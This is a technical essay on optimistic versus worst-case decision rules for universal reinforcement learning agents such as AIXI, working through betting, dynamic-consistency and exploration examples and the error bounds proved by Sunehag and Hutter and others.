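Wyeth and Hutter give conditions under which AIXI's usual value function equals the worst case over the probability its mixture leaves unassigned. They use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging when probabilities need not add up to 1. For the mixtures they consider, it equals the lowest expected value over all distributions that give each event at least its assigned probability. They prove that this integral gives the usual value function if there are finitely many possible rewards, none negative and one of them 0, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Under these conditions, the worst that can happen after the predictions stop is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

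The condition on zero matters, as one of the paper's examples shows. An agent has two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but at each step the history has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end of the history means death, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1.

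The only possible rewards here are 1 and 2. If the end of the history means ignorance instead, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. This adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3, and the worst-case rule now chooses action 2. An optimist would assume a reward of 2 at every step and value action 2 at 2. The worst-case rule is less cautious than the usual value function in this example, because even the worst continuation is better than death.

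Wyeth and Hutter also find a technical advantage for the worst case. A program can approximate the worst-case value from below if it can do the same for both the agent's utility function and the probabilities of its histories, and if the utility function is continuous and never negative. Other ways of assigning utility to unfinished histories can lack this property. The best case has a similar property, but from above, when the utility function is a computable discounted sum of bounded rewards. The best-case value then equals the maximum possible utility minus the worst-case shortfall from it, so a program can approximate the best-case value from above.

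They conclude that treating the missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism", and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute it. The simplest proposal, Solomonoff's normalisation, scales up the probabilities the mixture assigns. A mixture that gives rain 0.5 and dry weather 0.3 would then give them 0.625 and 0.375. This leaves a single distribution, so the agent needs neither the optimistic nor the worst-case rule.

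## Can an optimist be led into a sure loss or made to abandon its plans?

A rational optimist may accept both sides of a bet, so someone can charge it for each side. Suppose the agent's belief set contains the distributions (0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3) over rain and dry weather, and someone charges it 0.1 each for a rain bet, (1, −1), and a dry bet, (−1, 1). After the charge, the rain bet pays 0.9 for rain and −1.1 for dry weather, and the dry bet pays −1.1 for rain and 0.9 for dry weather.

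| Offer | Rain | Dry | Expected reward under (0.4, 0.6) | Expected reward under (0.7, 0.3) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain bet | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | Accept |
| Dry bet | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Accept |
| Both as a package | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Reject |

If the two offers come separately and the agent judges each by itself, it loses 0.2 whatever the weather. The looser axioms require it to accept each bet but reject the two as a package. The charges could be almost 0.4 for the rain bet and 0.2 for the dry bet. The agent also accepts every multiple of a bet it accepts, so the stakes have no limit.

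Sunehag and Hutter answer that an agent does not accept several bets at a time, so one that would accept either side of a bet is "not necessarily vulnerable" to such combinations. But an agent that takes one bet at a time still loses 0.2 for certain if the second offer comes while the first bet is open, so their defence holds only if each bet is settled before the next is offered.

Suppose the rain bet is on Monday's weather and the dry bet is on Tuesday's, and the agent is offered the second bet only after the first is settled. The loss is no longer certain, because the agent wins 1.8 in total if Monday is wet and Tuesday is dry. But if the probability of rain is the same on both days, the expected total is −0.2 whether that probability is 0.4 or 0.7, so the agent has accepted a pair of bets that loses on average under every distribution it considers.

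### Does it help to remember earlier bets?

Philosophers have mostly discussed the opposite problem, in which a cautious agent turns down a sure profit. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone whose probability for a proposition H ranges from 10% to 80%. They know in advance that they will be offered two bets in quick succession, one on H and one against it, each of which wins $15 or loses $10. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but someone who accepts only bets that are favorable at every probability in the range refuses both.

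An optimist who judged the offers separately would accept both and collect the $5. Someone could exploit this optimist by reversing the two bets. Their best-case expected rewards would then be $5 and $7.50, so the optimist would accept both and lose $5 for certain.

An optimist can avoid this loss by considering the bets it already holds and accepting a new one only if it raises the best-case expected reward of the whole collection. In the weather example, the rain bet alone has a best case of 0.3, and adding the dry bet would lower this to −0.2, so the agent refuses the dry bet. The same rule prevents a sure loss in any series of bets on the same event, even if the agent does not know which offers are coming. The agent starts with no bets and a best case of zero, and it never accepts a bet that lowers its best case, so it cannot reach the negative best case that a sure loss would have.

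A cautious agent needs to look ahead as well as remember. A person who follows the worst-case rule without looking ahead refuses Elga's first bet because it might lose, then refuses the second for the same reason. A person who looks ahead accepts the first bet, because they see that they would then accept the second and be guaranteed $5. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the worst-case rule escapes his argument for this reason, though he noted that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

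Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that an agent following the worst-case rule always accepts at least one of Elga's bets if it remembers its earlier choice, foresees its later one and knows that its beliefs will not change in between. He leaves open whether the optimistic rule has the same property. The optimistic rule does have it. Let a and b be the lowest and highest probabilities of H. If b is above 2/5, an agent that has refused the bet against H accepts the bet on H, because the best-case expected reward of that bet, 25b − 10, is positive. If b is 2/5 or less, refusing the bet against H leads to an expected reward of at most zero. Accepting it and refusing the bet on H has a best-case expected reward of 15 − 25a, which is at least 5 because a is also at most 2/5, so the agent accepts the bet against H.

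Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to all replies that rely on foresight. She argues that people with imprecise opinions waver, so they cannot predict their later choices or plan around them. For example, someone might buy a ticket on a whim at ten o'clock and, if the betting slips blew away, refuse the same ticket at five past. This is a good objection to using the worst-case rule to describe people. It has less force against a program that applies a fixed rule, and the optimist needs memory but not prediction to avoid a sure loss.

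Remembering past bets creates a different problem. The dry bet adds −1.1 or 0.9 to the agent's reward whether or not the agent holds the rain bet, yet the agent accepts it in one case and refuses it in the other. Elga's objection to letting past choices matter applies here, since the bet pays the same in both cases. Mahtani replies, on behalf of the worst-case rule, that the choices differ in something the agent cares about, its lowest expected total reward. An optimist can give the same reply about its highest expected total reward.

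Sunehag and Hutter's axioms rule out this reply if each new offer counts as a bet, so the reply requires applying them to the agent's total reward instead. This suits reinforcement learning, where value includes all future rewards, so a planner that looks far enough ahead already counts its open bets. It does not help with settled bets. On Tuesday, the agent cannot change Monday's reward, so remembering it gives the agent no reason to refuse the dry bet.

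### A plan the agent does not keep

If the agent knew on Monday that both offers were coming, its best plan would be to accept the rain bet and refuse the dry bet, which has an expected gain of 0.3 if the probability of rain is 0.7. On Tuesday it would accept the dry bet anyway, because that bet has an expected gain of 0.1 if the probability of rain is 0.4. The agent uses a different belief each day. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist can reverse its plans in this way because it recalculates its choice at every step.

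New information can cause a reversal too. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 or enter a game. If it enters, it sees a signal, A or B, and then either exits with 0.61 or continues. There is no discounting, and the belief set contains two environments:

- In environment 1, the signal is A with probability 0.9. Continuing pays 0.5 after A and 1 after B.
- In environment 2, the signal is B with probability 0.9. Continuing pays 0.5 after B and 1 after A.

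In both environments, then, continuing pays well only after the unlikely signal. The agent has five possible policies:

| Policy | Expected reward in environment 1 | Expected reward in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Enter and always exit | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Enter, exit after A, continue after B | 0.649 | 0.511 |
| Enter, continue after A, exit after B | 0.511 | 0.649 |
| Enter and always continue | 0.55 | 0.55 |

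The highest number in the table is 0.649, so the optimist enters. Suppose it plans to exit after A and continue after B, based on environment 1. If it then sees A, it can expect at most 0.61 in environment 1, but continuing yields 1 in environment 2, so it switches to environment 2 and continues. If it sees B, continuing yields 1 in environment 1, so it continues as planned. The agent therefore always continues, and its expected reward is 0.55 in both environments. It could have had 0.6 by not entering, or 0.61 by entering and always exiting.

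Each of these decisions follows the optimistic rule, but together they form a policy that the looser axioms forbid. Switching from "always exit" to "always continue" loses 0.06 in both environments, so a rational optimist that chose between whole policies would have to reject the switch. Sunehag and Hutter's representation theorem covers only a single choice, so it does not guarantee that an agent that makes a series of them will behave like a rational optimist over its lifetime.

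A Bayes-mixture agent cannot make this mistake. It continues after A only if its prior on environment 1 is below about 0.28, and after B only if that prior is above about 0.72, so no prior makes it continue after both. With equal priors, for example, continuing has an expected reward of 0.55 after either signal, so the agent exits and receives 0.61.

The optimist errs because it conditions each environment on the signal separately and ignores how well each one predicted the signal. Before entering, it weights environment 2's payment of 1 after A by 10%, the probability that environment 2 gives to A. Once A has appeared, it counts the payment in full. A Bayesian also conditions on A, but this lowers its probability for environment 2.

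If the optimist foresaw that it would always continue, it would value entering at 0.55 and take the 0.6 instead. That is better, but it still gives up 0.01 because it knows it would not exit. An optimist that committed to its first plan would earn 0.649 in environment 1 but only 0.511 in environment 2, which is worse than always continuing.

Economists call the missing property *dynamic consistency*. If an agent with this property would prefer one plan to another after every possible signal, it also prefers that plan beforehand. The optimist prefers continuing after either signal, but before the signal it ranks "always continue" below "always exit". Pitis's condition on the ranking of plans is weaker, because it covers only the agent's own action and not the environment's response. The optimist satisfies it when it enters, because it keeps to its plan until the signal appears.

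The optimist does badly in this example because the game is played only once. If the agent played repeatedly in the same environment, the first payment for continuing would reveal which environment it was in. From the second round on, it could earn 0.649 per round instead of the 0.61 from always exiting.

### Discarding unlikely environments

Sunehag and Hutter's agent for stochastic environments tracks how well each environment has predicted the history. It discards an environment when the probability that environment assigned to the history, divided by the highest probability any environment assigned to it, falls to a threshold z or below.

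After signal A, this ratio for environment 2 is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. With z = 0.2, the agent discards environment 2 and exits, since continuing yields only 0.5 in environment 1. After signal B, it discards environment 1 and exits for the same reason. Its expected reward is now 0.61 in both environments. The agent had planned to continue after B, so it still abandons its original plan, but it no longer incurs the loss.

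With z = 0.1, the agent keeps both environments and earns 0.55 as before. A higher threshold prevents more reversals but makes the agent more likely to discard the true environment. With z = 0.2, the agent does so whenever the unlikely signal appears, and it then exits with 0.61 when it could have earned 1.

Less informative signals make the problem harder to prevent. Suppose the likely signal has probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, and continuing after it yields 0.2 instead of 0.5. The agent now expects 0.727 from its plan, but it again continues after either signal and earns 0.44. The ratio after one signal is 3/7, so a threshold of 0.2 discards nothing.

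In the betting example, evidence also builds up slowly. If one of the agent's two environments gives rain a constant probability of 0.4, the other gives it 0.7, and z is 0.1, the agent takes roughly twelve days on average to discard one of them. Until then, someone can keep offering it the rain bet and the dry bet on alternate days and make an average profit of 0.2 per pair. Once only one environment is left, the agent accepts one of the bets and refuses the other.

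### Rectangular belief sets

Another way to prevent reversals is to restrict the belief set. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives axioms for worst-case agents that make decisions over time. Its central axiom, dynamic consistency, leads to belief sets called "rectangular", which the agent updates by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately.

A belief set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next signal with other members' probabilities for what follows each signal. The agent can then calculate a plan's best case backwards, by finding the best case after each signal and then choosing the most favourable probabilities for the signals. Any option that looks best after a signal was therefore already part of the best plan. The same calculation works for the worst case, with the least favourable probabilities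 at each stage.

The belief set in the game is not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires allowing every combination of the two signal probabilities, the two payments for continuing after A and the two payments for continuing after B, which gives eight environments. Two of them pay 1 for continuing after either signal. With this set, the optimist plans from the start to enter and always continue, expecting a reward of 1, and it keeps to this plan.

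However, the agent still behaves as before, so if the true environment is one of the original two, it still earns 0.55 on average. Making the belief set rectangular removed the conflict between the agent's plan and its actions by adding environments that justify the actions. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the agent has any reason to think that continuing might give a reward of 1 after both signals, a possibility the original belief set excluded.

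Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, propose enlarging a belief set in just this way. They treat its members as the opinions of experts and add new experts until they reach the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. Their agent follows the worst-case rule, for which rectangularity is necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency. Additional experts make a cautious agent more cautious but an optimist more hopeful, so enlarging the set can be riskier for an optimist. In the game, the cautious agent enters and always exits with either the original or the enlarged set.

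Enlarging the set can also prevent learning. In the betting example, the agent began with two environments, each with a constant probability of rain. The smallest rectangular set that contains them lets the probability be 0.4 or 0.7 on each day, regardless of the days before. An optimist with this set accepts Monday's rain bet and Tuesday's dry bet as part of one consistent plan, which has an expected gain of 0.4 if the probability of rain falls from 0.7 to 0.4 overnight. Past weather never narrows the range for the next day, so if the true probability is constant, the agent keeps losing an average of 0.2 per pair of bets.

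Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the original belief set and obtain dynamic consistency by updating only some of its members. Which ones the agent keeps depends on its preferences, what it has observed, the options it had and the plan it chose. Their rules are for worst-case agents, but an optimist could also select beliefs that preserve its plan. If it entered because of environment 1, it would keep only environment 1 after either signal, and so exit after A and continue after B as planned. The likelihood threshold instead discards environment 1 after signal B, because environment 1 made that signal improbable.

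### The stitched environment

Sunehag and Hutter use a similar recombination of environments in their proofs. At each history, the optimist favours the environment in which the best policy has the highest expected return from that point on. They define a new environment, ν̂, that responds as the currently favoured environment would. Suppose the agent favours environment 1 before it enters the game. Then ν̂ gives signal A with probability 0.9, as environment 1 does. After A the agent favours environment 2, which gives a reward of 1 for continuing, and after B it favours environment 1, which also gives a reward of 1. So ν̂ gives a reward of 1 for continuing after either signal. It combines parts of the two original environments and is one of the eight members of the rectangular set.

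Lemma 24 of the 2015 article states that the optimist's policy π° does at least as well in this stitched environment as any policy does in any environment in the original set:

V(π°, ν̂) ≥ max over ν and π of V(π, ν).

The proof builds the stitched environment one step at a time. It starts with the environment the agent favours first, the one whose best policy has the highest value in the set. After the first step, it replaces the rest of that environment with the one the agent favours then. The new environment has at least as high a value from that point on, so neither this replacement nor any later one can lower the total. In the game, the value rises from 0.649 to 1.

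In this example, the optimist's behaviour is also optimal in the stitched environment, because no policy can earn more than 1 there. An agent that was certain of ν̂ from the beginning would have made the same choices without changing its mind. Sunehag and Hutter write that the policy maximises value in the stitched environment at every step, but their lemma does not prove this claim, which can be false. If the reward for staying out is raised from 0.6 to 0.7, the optimist stays out because it expects only 0.649 from entering, although entering and continuing would have earned 1 in the stitched environment. The lemma still holds, since the optimist's 0.7 equals the highest value in the original set.

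If the belief set is rectangular, the stronger claim is true. The stitched environment then belongs to the set, so no policy can earn more in it than the highest value in the set. The optimist earns at least that much by the lemma, so its policy is optimal in the stitched environment. In the game, an agent with the rectangular set recognizes from the start that entering might be worth 1, so it enters even when staying out pays 0.7.

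The mistake does not affect the article's convergence theorems, which use only the inequality. To get from the stitched environment to the true one, those proofs also require the optimist's policy to have nearly the same value in every environment in the belief set after every history, not just at the start. In the game, "always continue" has a value of exactly 0.55 in both environments before the signal, but after A its value is 0.5 in one and 1 in the other.

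### When a favoured environment stays favoured

These reversals cannot happen if all the environments in the set are deterministic. Lemma 28 covers an optimist that discards an environment as soon as an observation or reward contradicts it. Suppose that an environment ν\* and a policy π\* together give the highest value among all the environments that fit the history so far. If the agent follows π\* for a while and nothing contradicts ν\*, the pair still gives the highest value.

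To see why, suppose that k steps later another surviving environment, ν̃, offered more under some policy π̃. Both environments have correctly predicted everything the agent saw, so both gave it the same discounted reward C during those steps. From the earlier history, the value of a policy in either environment is

C + γᵏ × (its value k steps later).

An agent in ν̃ could have followed π\* for k steps and then switched to π̃. This plan would have had a higher value in ν̃ than π\* had in ν\*, which contradicts the assumption that ν\* and π\* gave the highest value. The argument uses geometric discounting, which shrinks later rewards by the same factor in both environments. It also uses determinism, because a deterministic environment gives the observed history probability 1 or 0, so later rewards are never multiplied by a small probability that disappears once an unlikely signal has been seen.

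One can check this by making the signals in the game certain, so that environment 1 always shows A and environment 2 always shows B. The best plan is now to enter and then exit, which is worth 0.61. If A appears, it rules out environment 2, where continuing after A gives 1, so the agent exits as planned.

For deterministic classes, Sunehag and Hutter can therefore describe a "conservative" optimist, which keeps its favoured environment until an observation contradicts it. A "liberal" optimist recalculates at every step, but until its favoured environment is contradicted, it can switch only to another that offers exactly as much reward. When environments involve chance, an environment can stop being the favourite without being contradicted or discarded, as environment 1 does after signal A when z = 0.1. Sunehag and Hutter use only the liberal agent for such environments.

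## What does optimism gain in learning, and what does it risk?

The Bayes-mixture agent that always presses the left button makes perfectly accurate predictions, because it only has to predict what that button does. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI similarly learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it does not take.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would do well on average in the long run in any computable environment. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Changing the prior would not help, because the result covers every Bayes-mixture agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments.

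### How well can any agent learn?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether other agents could do better. They consider the gap at each step between an agent's value and the best value attainable from the history it has reached. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero, and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. AIXI fails to meet even the weaker standard, which allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, provided the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

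No deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment. With geometric discounting, a two-button example shows why. In the first environment, button A always gives a reward of 0.5 and button B gives nothing. The agent loses 0.5 each time it presses B, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing it, say after step 1,000. The second environment is identical through step 1,000, but B gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so it never presses B again and misses half the reward available in the second one.

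A weakly optimal agent can avoid this trap by testing B at longer and longer intervals. But no deterministic computer program can be weakly optimal in every computable environment. An environment can run the agent's program to compute its next action, then give a reward of 1 for any action except that one. The agent gets no reward, though at every step another action would have given it 1.

Whether an agent can be weakly optimal also depends on the discount function. Suppose the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). At step t, half the remaining weight then lies in the next t steps, so the agent looks about as many steps ahead as it has already taken. A large reward could be worth having even if it became available only after t bad steps in a row. To rule out such a reward, the agent would have to keep running tests that each last about t steps, which would permanently lower its average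 value. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent, computable or not, is weakly optimal with this discount function.

With geometric discounting, they do construct a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments. It acts as if it were in the first environment that fits its history, from a list of all computable deterministic environments. At step n, it also starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. The bursts eventually become long enough to discover anything within the agent's fixed horizon, but with natural logarithms they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps. No computer can run this agent, because no program can work out in general which environment on the list is the first to fit.

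In their 2012 paper, Sunehag and Hutter instead want an agent that eventually acts well at every step, without any bursts of exploration. To get this, they give up the class of all computable environments and mostly consider finite classes.

### A walk along a line

In an example from the 2015 article, an agent starts at the left end of a line of six positions and can move one position left or right at each step. It receives 0 at the left end and −1 at each of the four positions in the middle. At the right end it receives +1 in the good environment and −1 in the bad one. (The article defines the first environment as the good one but then discusses the second as if it were, which seems to be a slip.)

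The article does not specify a discount factor. If γ = 0.9, the walk through the middle loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 in discounted reward, and a reward of 1 at every step from then on is worth 6.56.

| Policy | Value if good | Value if bad | Value in the mixture, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the left end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the right end, and return if it pays −1 | 3.12 | −6.13 | −1.50 |

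Neither environment is much simpler than the other, so a prior that favours simplicity gives them similar weights. With equal weights, a Bayes-mixture agent never sets out. It would need a weight of about 0.66 on the good environment, or a discount factor above about 0.93.

An optimist with both environments in its belief set compares 3.12 with 0 and sets out. If the environment is good, it earns 1 at every step once it arrives. If the environment is bad, it walks back, having lost 6.13 in discounted reward.

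Whether the walk was a good idea depends on the horizon the designer actually cares about. If the two environments are equally likely, the walk loses 1.50 in discounted reward on average. But if the designer wants to maximize total reward over 1,000 steps, the walk gains 992 in the good environment and loses only 9 in the bad one.

A designer can also make a Bayes-mixture agent explore by changing its prior. Sunehag and Hutter add a third environment in which the right end gives a very high reward. If this environment has a weight of 0.1 and the other two have 0.45 each, the agent heads for the right end as long as the reward there in the third environment is more than about 2.6 per step. When the agent arrives, it sees the actual reward and rules out the third environment. This agent obeys the strict axioms, so exploring does not require the looser ones. But the designer has to give significant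 weight to an environment that there may be no other reason to include.

### Priors that dominate the true environment

The article's theorem for a single prior generalises this example. It assumes that the mixture dominates the true environment, which holds if the true environment has positive weight in it. It also assumes *optimism*, meaning that from some time on, the best attainable value is at least as high in the mixture as in the true environment. Under these assumptions, the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value converges to zero with probability 1.

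Domination ensures, by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962), that the mixture's probabilities for everything that will happen under the agent's own policy converge to the true ones. Suppose they are within 0.01 of the true probabilities for every possible event, and γ = 0.9. The policy's value in the mixture is then within 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 of its true value. Since the agent follows the best policy in the mixture, optimism ensures that the policy's value there is at least the best value truly attainable. The policy's true value is therefore at most 0.1 below the best attainable.

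The agent that stays at the left end in the good environment satisfies domination but not optimism. It predicts its own future perfectly, but the best value in its mixture is 0, while the best true value is 3.12.

If the agent has a finite set of priors, each must dominate the true environment, but at any given time only one has to be optimistic. In the button example, an optimistic agent whose priors give the generous environment weights of 0.05 and 0.08 presses left forever, because both weights are below the threshold of 1/11. Having several priors therefore helps only if at least one of them gives the generous environment enough weight.

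The proof for several priors uses the stitched environment, so it requires the priors to agree on the agent's value after every possible continuation of its history. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees agreement only after the likely continuations. The result for several priors still holds, because the other continuations are too improbable to affect the values much.

When Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic AIXI uses several universal priors, each prior dominates every computable environment, but the optimism condition cannot hold in all of those environments. If it did, this deterministic agent would be strongly optimal in the whole class, which Lattimore and Hutter proved impossible. Adding more universal priors may widen the range of environments in which the agent learns to act well, but no finite number of them will cover the whole class.

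### A finite list that includes the true environment

A deterministic environment gives probability 0 to any history it does not predict, so it cannot dominate a different environment. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter assume instead that the true environment is on the agent's finite list. The optimistic agent removes an environment from the list when the agent's history contradicts it.

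Each contradiction shortens the list, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the favoured environment correctly predicts everything that follows the agent's actions, including the rewards. The true environment is still on the list, so the favoured environment must predict at least as much reward as the true environment can give. The agent receives the predicted reward and is therefore acting optimally. The favoured environment may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

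They also limit the number of errors, meaning steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best attainable. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. All the rewards more than 44 steps away are together worth less than 0.1, so if the favourite survives the next 44 steps, the agent gets within 0.1 of what it promised. Errors can therefore occur only in the 44 steps before a contradiction. A list of 10 environments allows at most nine contradictions, and so at most 396 errors. The article uses a slightly looser formula:

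(number of environments − 1) × −ln(ε(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) = 9 × 46.05 ≈ 414.

The 2012 paper multiplies by the full number of environments, which gives about 460.

This bound limits how many errors the agent makes, but not when it makes them or how severe they are. In the bad line environment, the agent makes five errors, one each time it decides to keep going right. With a different list, the first contradiction might come only after a million steps.

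In general, the bound has to grow in proportion to the number of environments. Suppose one button out of n gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the agent's list has one environment for each possibility. Each wrong press rules out only one environment, so the agent may press n − 1 wrong buttons before it finds the right one. Realistic problems have millions of possible environments, which makes such a bound too large to be useful.

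### Building environments from laws

Sunehag and Hutter obtain a better bound by constructing environments from *laws*. A law predicts some features of the next observation from the history and the latest action. The reward counts as a feature. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws together predict every feature and never contradict one another.

Suppose each observation consists of 20 binary features that never change. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature (always 0 or always 1). Each environment follows 20 of these laws, so at most 20 can turn out to be wrong. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, counting laws instead of environments lowers the bound from about 48 million errors to about 921.

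The agent behaves exactly as before. An observation contradicts an environment only if it contradicts one of the laws that define it, so the agent rules out the same environments either way. The laws give a better estimate of how often the agent can be surprised. Even this estimate is much too high in the example, because the first observation reveals all 20 features at once. The estimate would be more realistic if the agent had to test 20 switches one by one, since each test could then refute only one law. A Markov decision process has a similar structure, because learning the effect of one action in one state rules out every environment where that effect is different.

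### Environments that involve chance

If chance is involved, the optimist uses the likelihood threshold z to discard environments, and it might discard the true one by mistake. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − z × (number of environments − 1),

its value eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best attainable. With 10 environments and z = 0.01, this probability is at least 0.91. With z = 0.2, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

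The formula comes from dividing the probability that a wrong environment assigns to the history so far by the probability that the true environment assigns to it. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. By Doob's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/z, the level at which the agent would discard the true environment, is at most z. Adding up these probabilities for all the wrong environments gives the formula. If the true environment survives, each wrong one either becomes so improbable that the agent discards it, or its predictions under the agent's policy converge to those of the true one. The argument for several priors then applies, with the true environment as the optimistic prior.

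This theorem does not limit the number of errors, so Sunehag and Hutter combine the optimistic rule with MERL's method for discarding environments to get a limit. A step counts as a test when the environments disagree by more than ε/4 about the reward for the agent's action. The agent discards an environment whose predictions have been too far off over enough tests. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of errors is at most proportional to the number of environments divided by the square of the tolerance ε.

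They prove this only for γ = 0, when only the next reward counts. For every other discount factor, where the agent has to plan ahead, they conjecture that the optimist matches the bound already proved for MERL, which they consider irrational. They make a similar conjecture about an optimistic version of BayesExp.

### Infinite lists

An optimistic agent can fail badly if it considers infinitely many environments at once. Suppose the left button pays 0.5 and the right button never pays. For every k, the agent's list includes an environment in which the right button pays 1 from step k onwards. Each time the agent presses right and gets nothing, it rules out the environments in which the payments should have begun. But there is always another in which they begin at the next step, so the agent presses right forever and earns nothing.

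Sunehag and Hutter avoid this by having the agent start with a finite set and add environments one at a time. The agent counts the steps at which the environments in the set disagree about the value of what it is about to do. It adds a new environment only when this count is below a budget N(t), which increases with time.

For deterministic environments, they prove that the number of errors is at most this count plus the number of steps before the true environment joins the set. If the number of environments introduced by step t is limited to N(t), and N(t) grows more slowly than t, the share of steps with errors falls to zero and the agent is weakly optimal.

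Suppose the budget is √t. In its first million steps, the agent makes at most about 1,000 errors beyond those it makes before adding the true environment to the set. But if the true environment is number 1,000 on the list, the agent cannot add it until about step 1,000,000. With a larger budget, the agent would add it sooner but make more errors later.

The theorem applies to γ = 0. Sunehag and Hutter explain that when the agent also cares about later rewards, a new environment can change its plans without any contradiction. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each addition after the true environment has joined could cause up to about 92 errors. The agent also needs the list of environments, and no program can list all and only the computable deterministic ones.

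The results are weaker for infinite lists of environments that involve chance. Every environment must dominate the true one, and for every history at least one must be optimistic. The number of errors is again at most the number of disagreements plus a constant. But the disagreement after each addition may last arbitrarily long, so the share of steps with errors might not fall to zero. Sunehag and Hutter left this problem for future work.

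### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved a guarantee for infinite classes of environments that involve chance, without an optimism condition. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, starts with a prior, as a Bayes-mixture agent does. It then draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that environment, whereas a Bayes-mixture agent averages over all of them. In their version, the agent follows that policy for one effective horizon before it draws again.

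On the line, a Thompson agent that gives each environment a probability of 0.5 heads right as soon as it draws the good one. Staying at the left end provides no evidence about which environment it is in, so each draw has a 0.5 chance of sending it right. The Thompson agent therefore usually leaves within a few draws, while the optimist leaves immediately and the Bayes-mixture agent never leaves.

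Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value converges to zero, as long as the true environment has positive prior probability. Serious mistakes become less and less likely but may never stop. In one of their examples, the agent considers infinitely many environments in which a better path opens at some later time. It keeps checking the path forever, and with γ = 0.9 each check loses at least 0.45 in value, so the agent is not strongly optimal. In 2016 it was still an open question whether any policy that randomises could be strongly optimal.

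An agent can fail to be strongly optimal and still lose little reward. Suppose it presses a worthless button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a button that gives a reward of 1 at every other step. It never stops making mistakes, but it makes only 20 of them in the first million steps.

Leike and colleagues also consider *regret*, the total undiscounted reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. They prove that average regret per step falls to zero if the environment is *recoverable*. In a recoverable environment, an agent that behaves badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy can expect almost the same value from that point as if it had always followed the best policy. The proof applies to any agent whose expected gap converges to zero, including optimists that meet the conditions for several dominating priors.

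Recoverability is a strong requirement with geometric discounting. In the good line environment, an agent still at the left end after a million steps can attain a value of at most 3.12, while one that walked to the right end at the start has a value of 10. This difference never shrinks, so the environment is not recoverable. With a discount function whose horizon grows over time, the value lost during the four-step walk would eventually become negligible.

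An optimist's exploration may lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments with one reliable button and n others. The reliable button gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose n = 100, the reliable button gives 0.95 and γ = 0.9. A Bayes-mixture agent that considers all 100 possibilities equally likely keeps pressing the reliable button. A Thompson agent and an optimist each try about half the other buttons, on average, before finding the best one. The optimist loses about 47 in reward while searching, then needs about 940 steps to recover it at 0.05 per step.

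Thompson sampling uses the probabilities of environments, but the optimistic rule ignores them once an environment is in the belief set. A Thompson agent acts on an environment with probability 0.01 in about one draw in a hundred, while an optimist acts on it immediately if it would give the most reward.

### When exploration does permanent harm

All the guarantees about value compare the agent with the best it could do from the history it has reached. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, every action is optimal once the agent is in hell. The agent has therefore made only one error, but with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that error loses it 10 in discounted reward, the largest possible loss.

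Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could also achieve optimality by destroying itself, since it would have no better option afterwards. They therefore consider it a very bad idea only to minimize errors, and they combine their bounds with the requirement that the agent be rational. This requirement prevents an agent from destroying itself if another policy is better in every environment it considers, but it does not help if one of those environments would reward the fatal action.

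Suppose a blue button always gives a reward of 0.9. A red button leads either to a treasure, with a reward of 1 forever, or to a trap, with a reward of 0 forever. When γ = 0.9, blue is worth 9 and red is worth 10 or 0. A Bayes-mixture agent presses red only if it gives the treasure a probability above 0.9. The optimist presses red however improbable the treasure is, as long as its belief set includes an environment with the treasure. Here it risks 9 to gain 1 and cannot recover, whereas on the line it risked 6.13 to gain 3.12 and could walk back.

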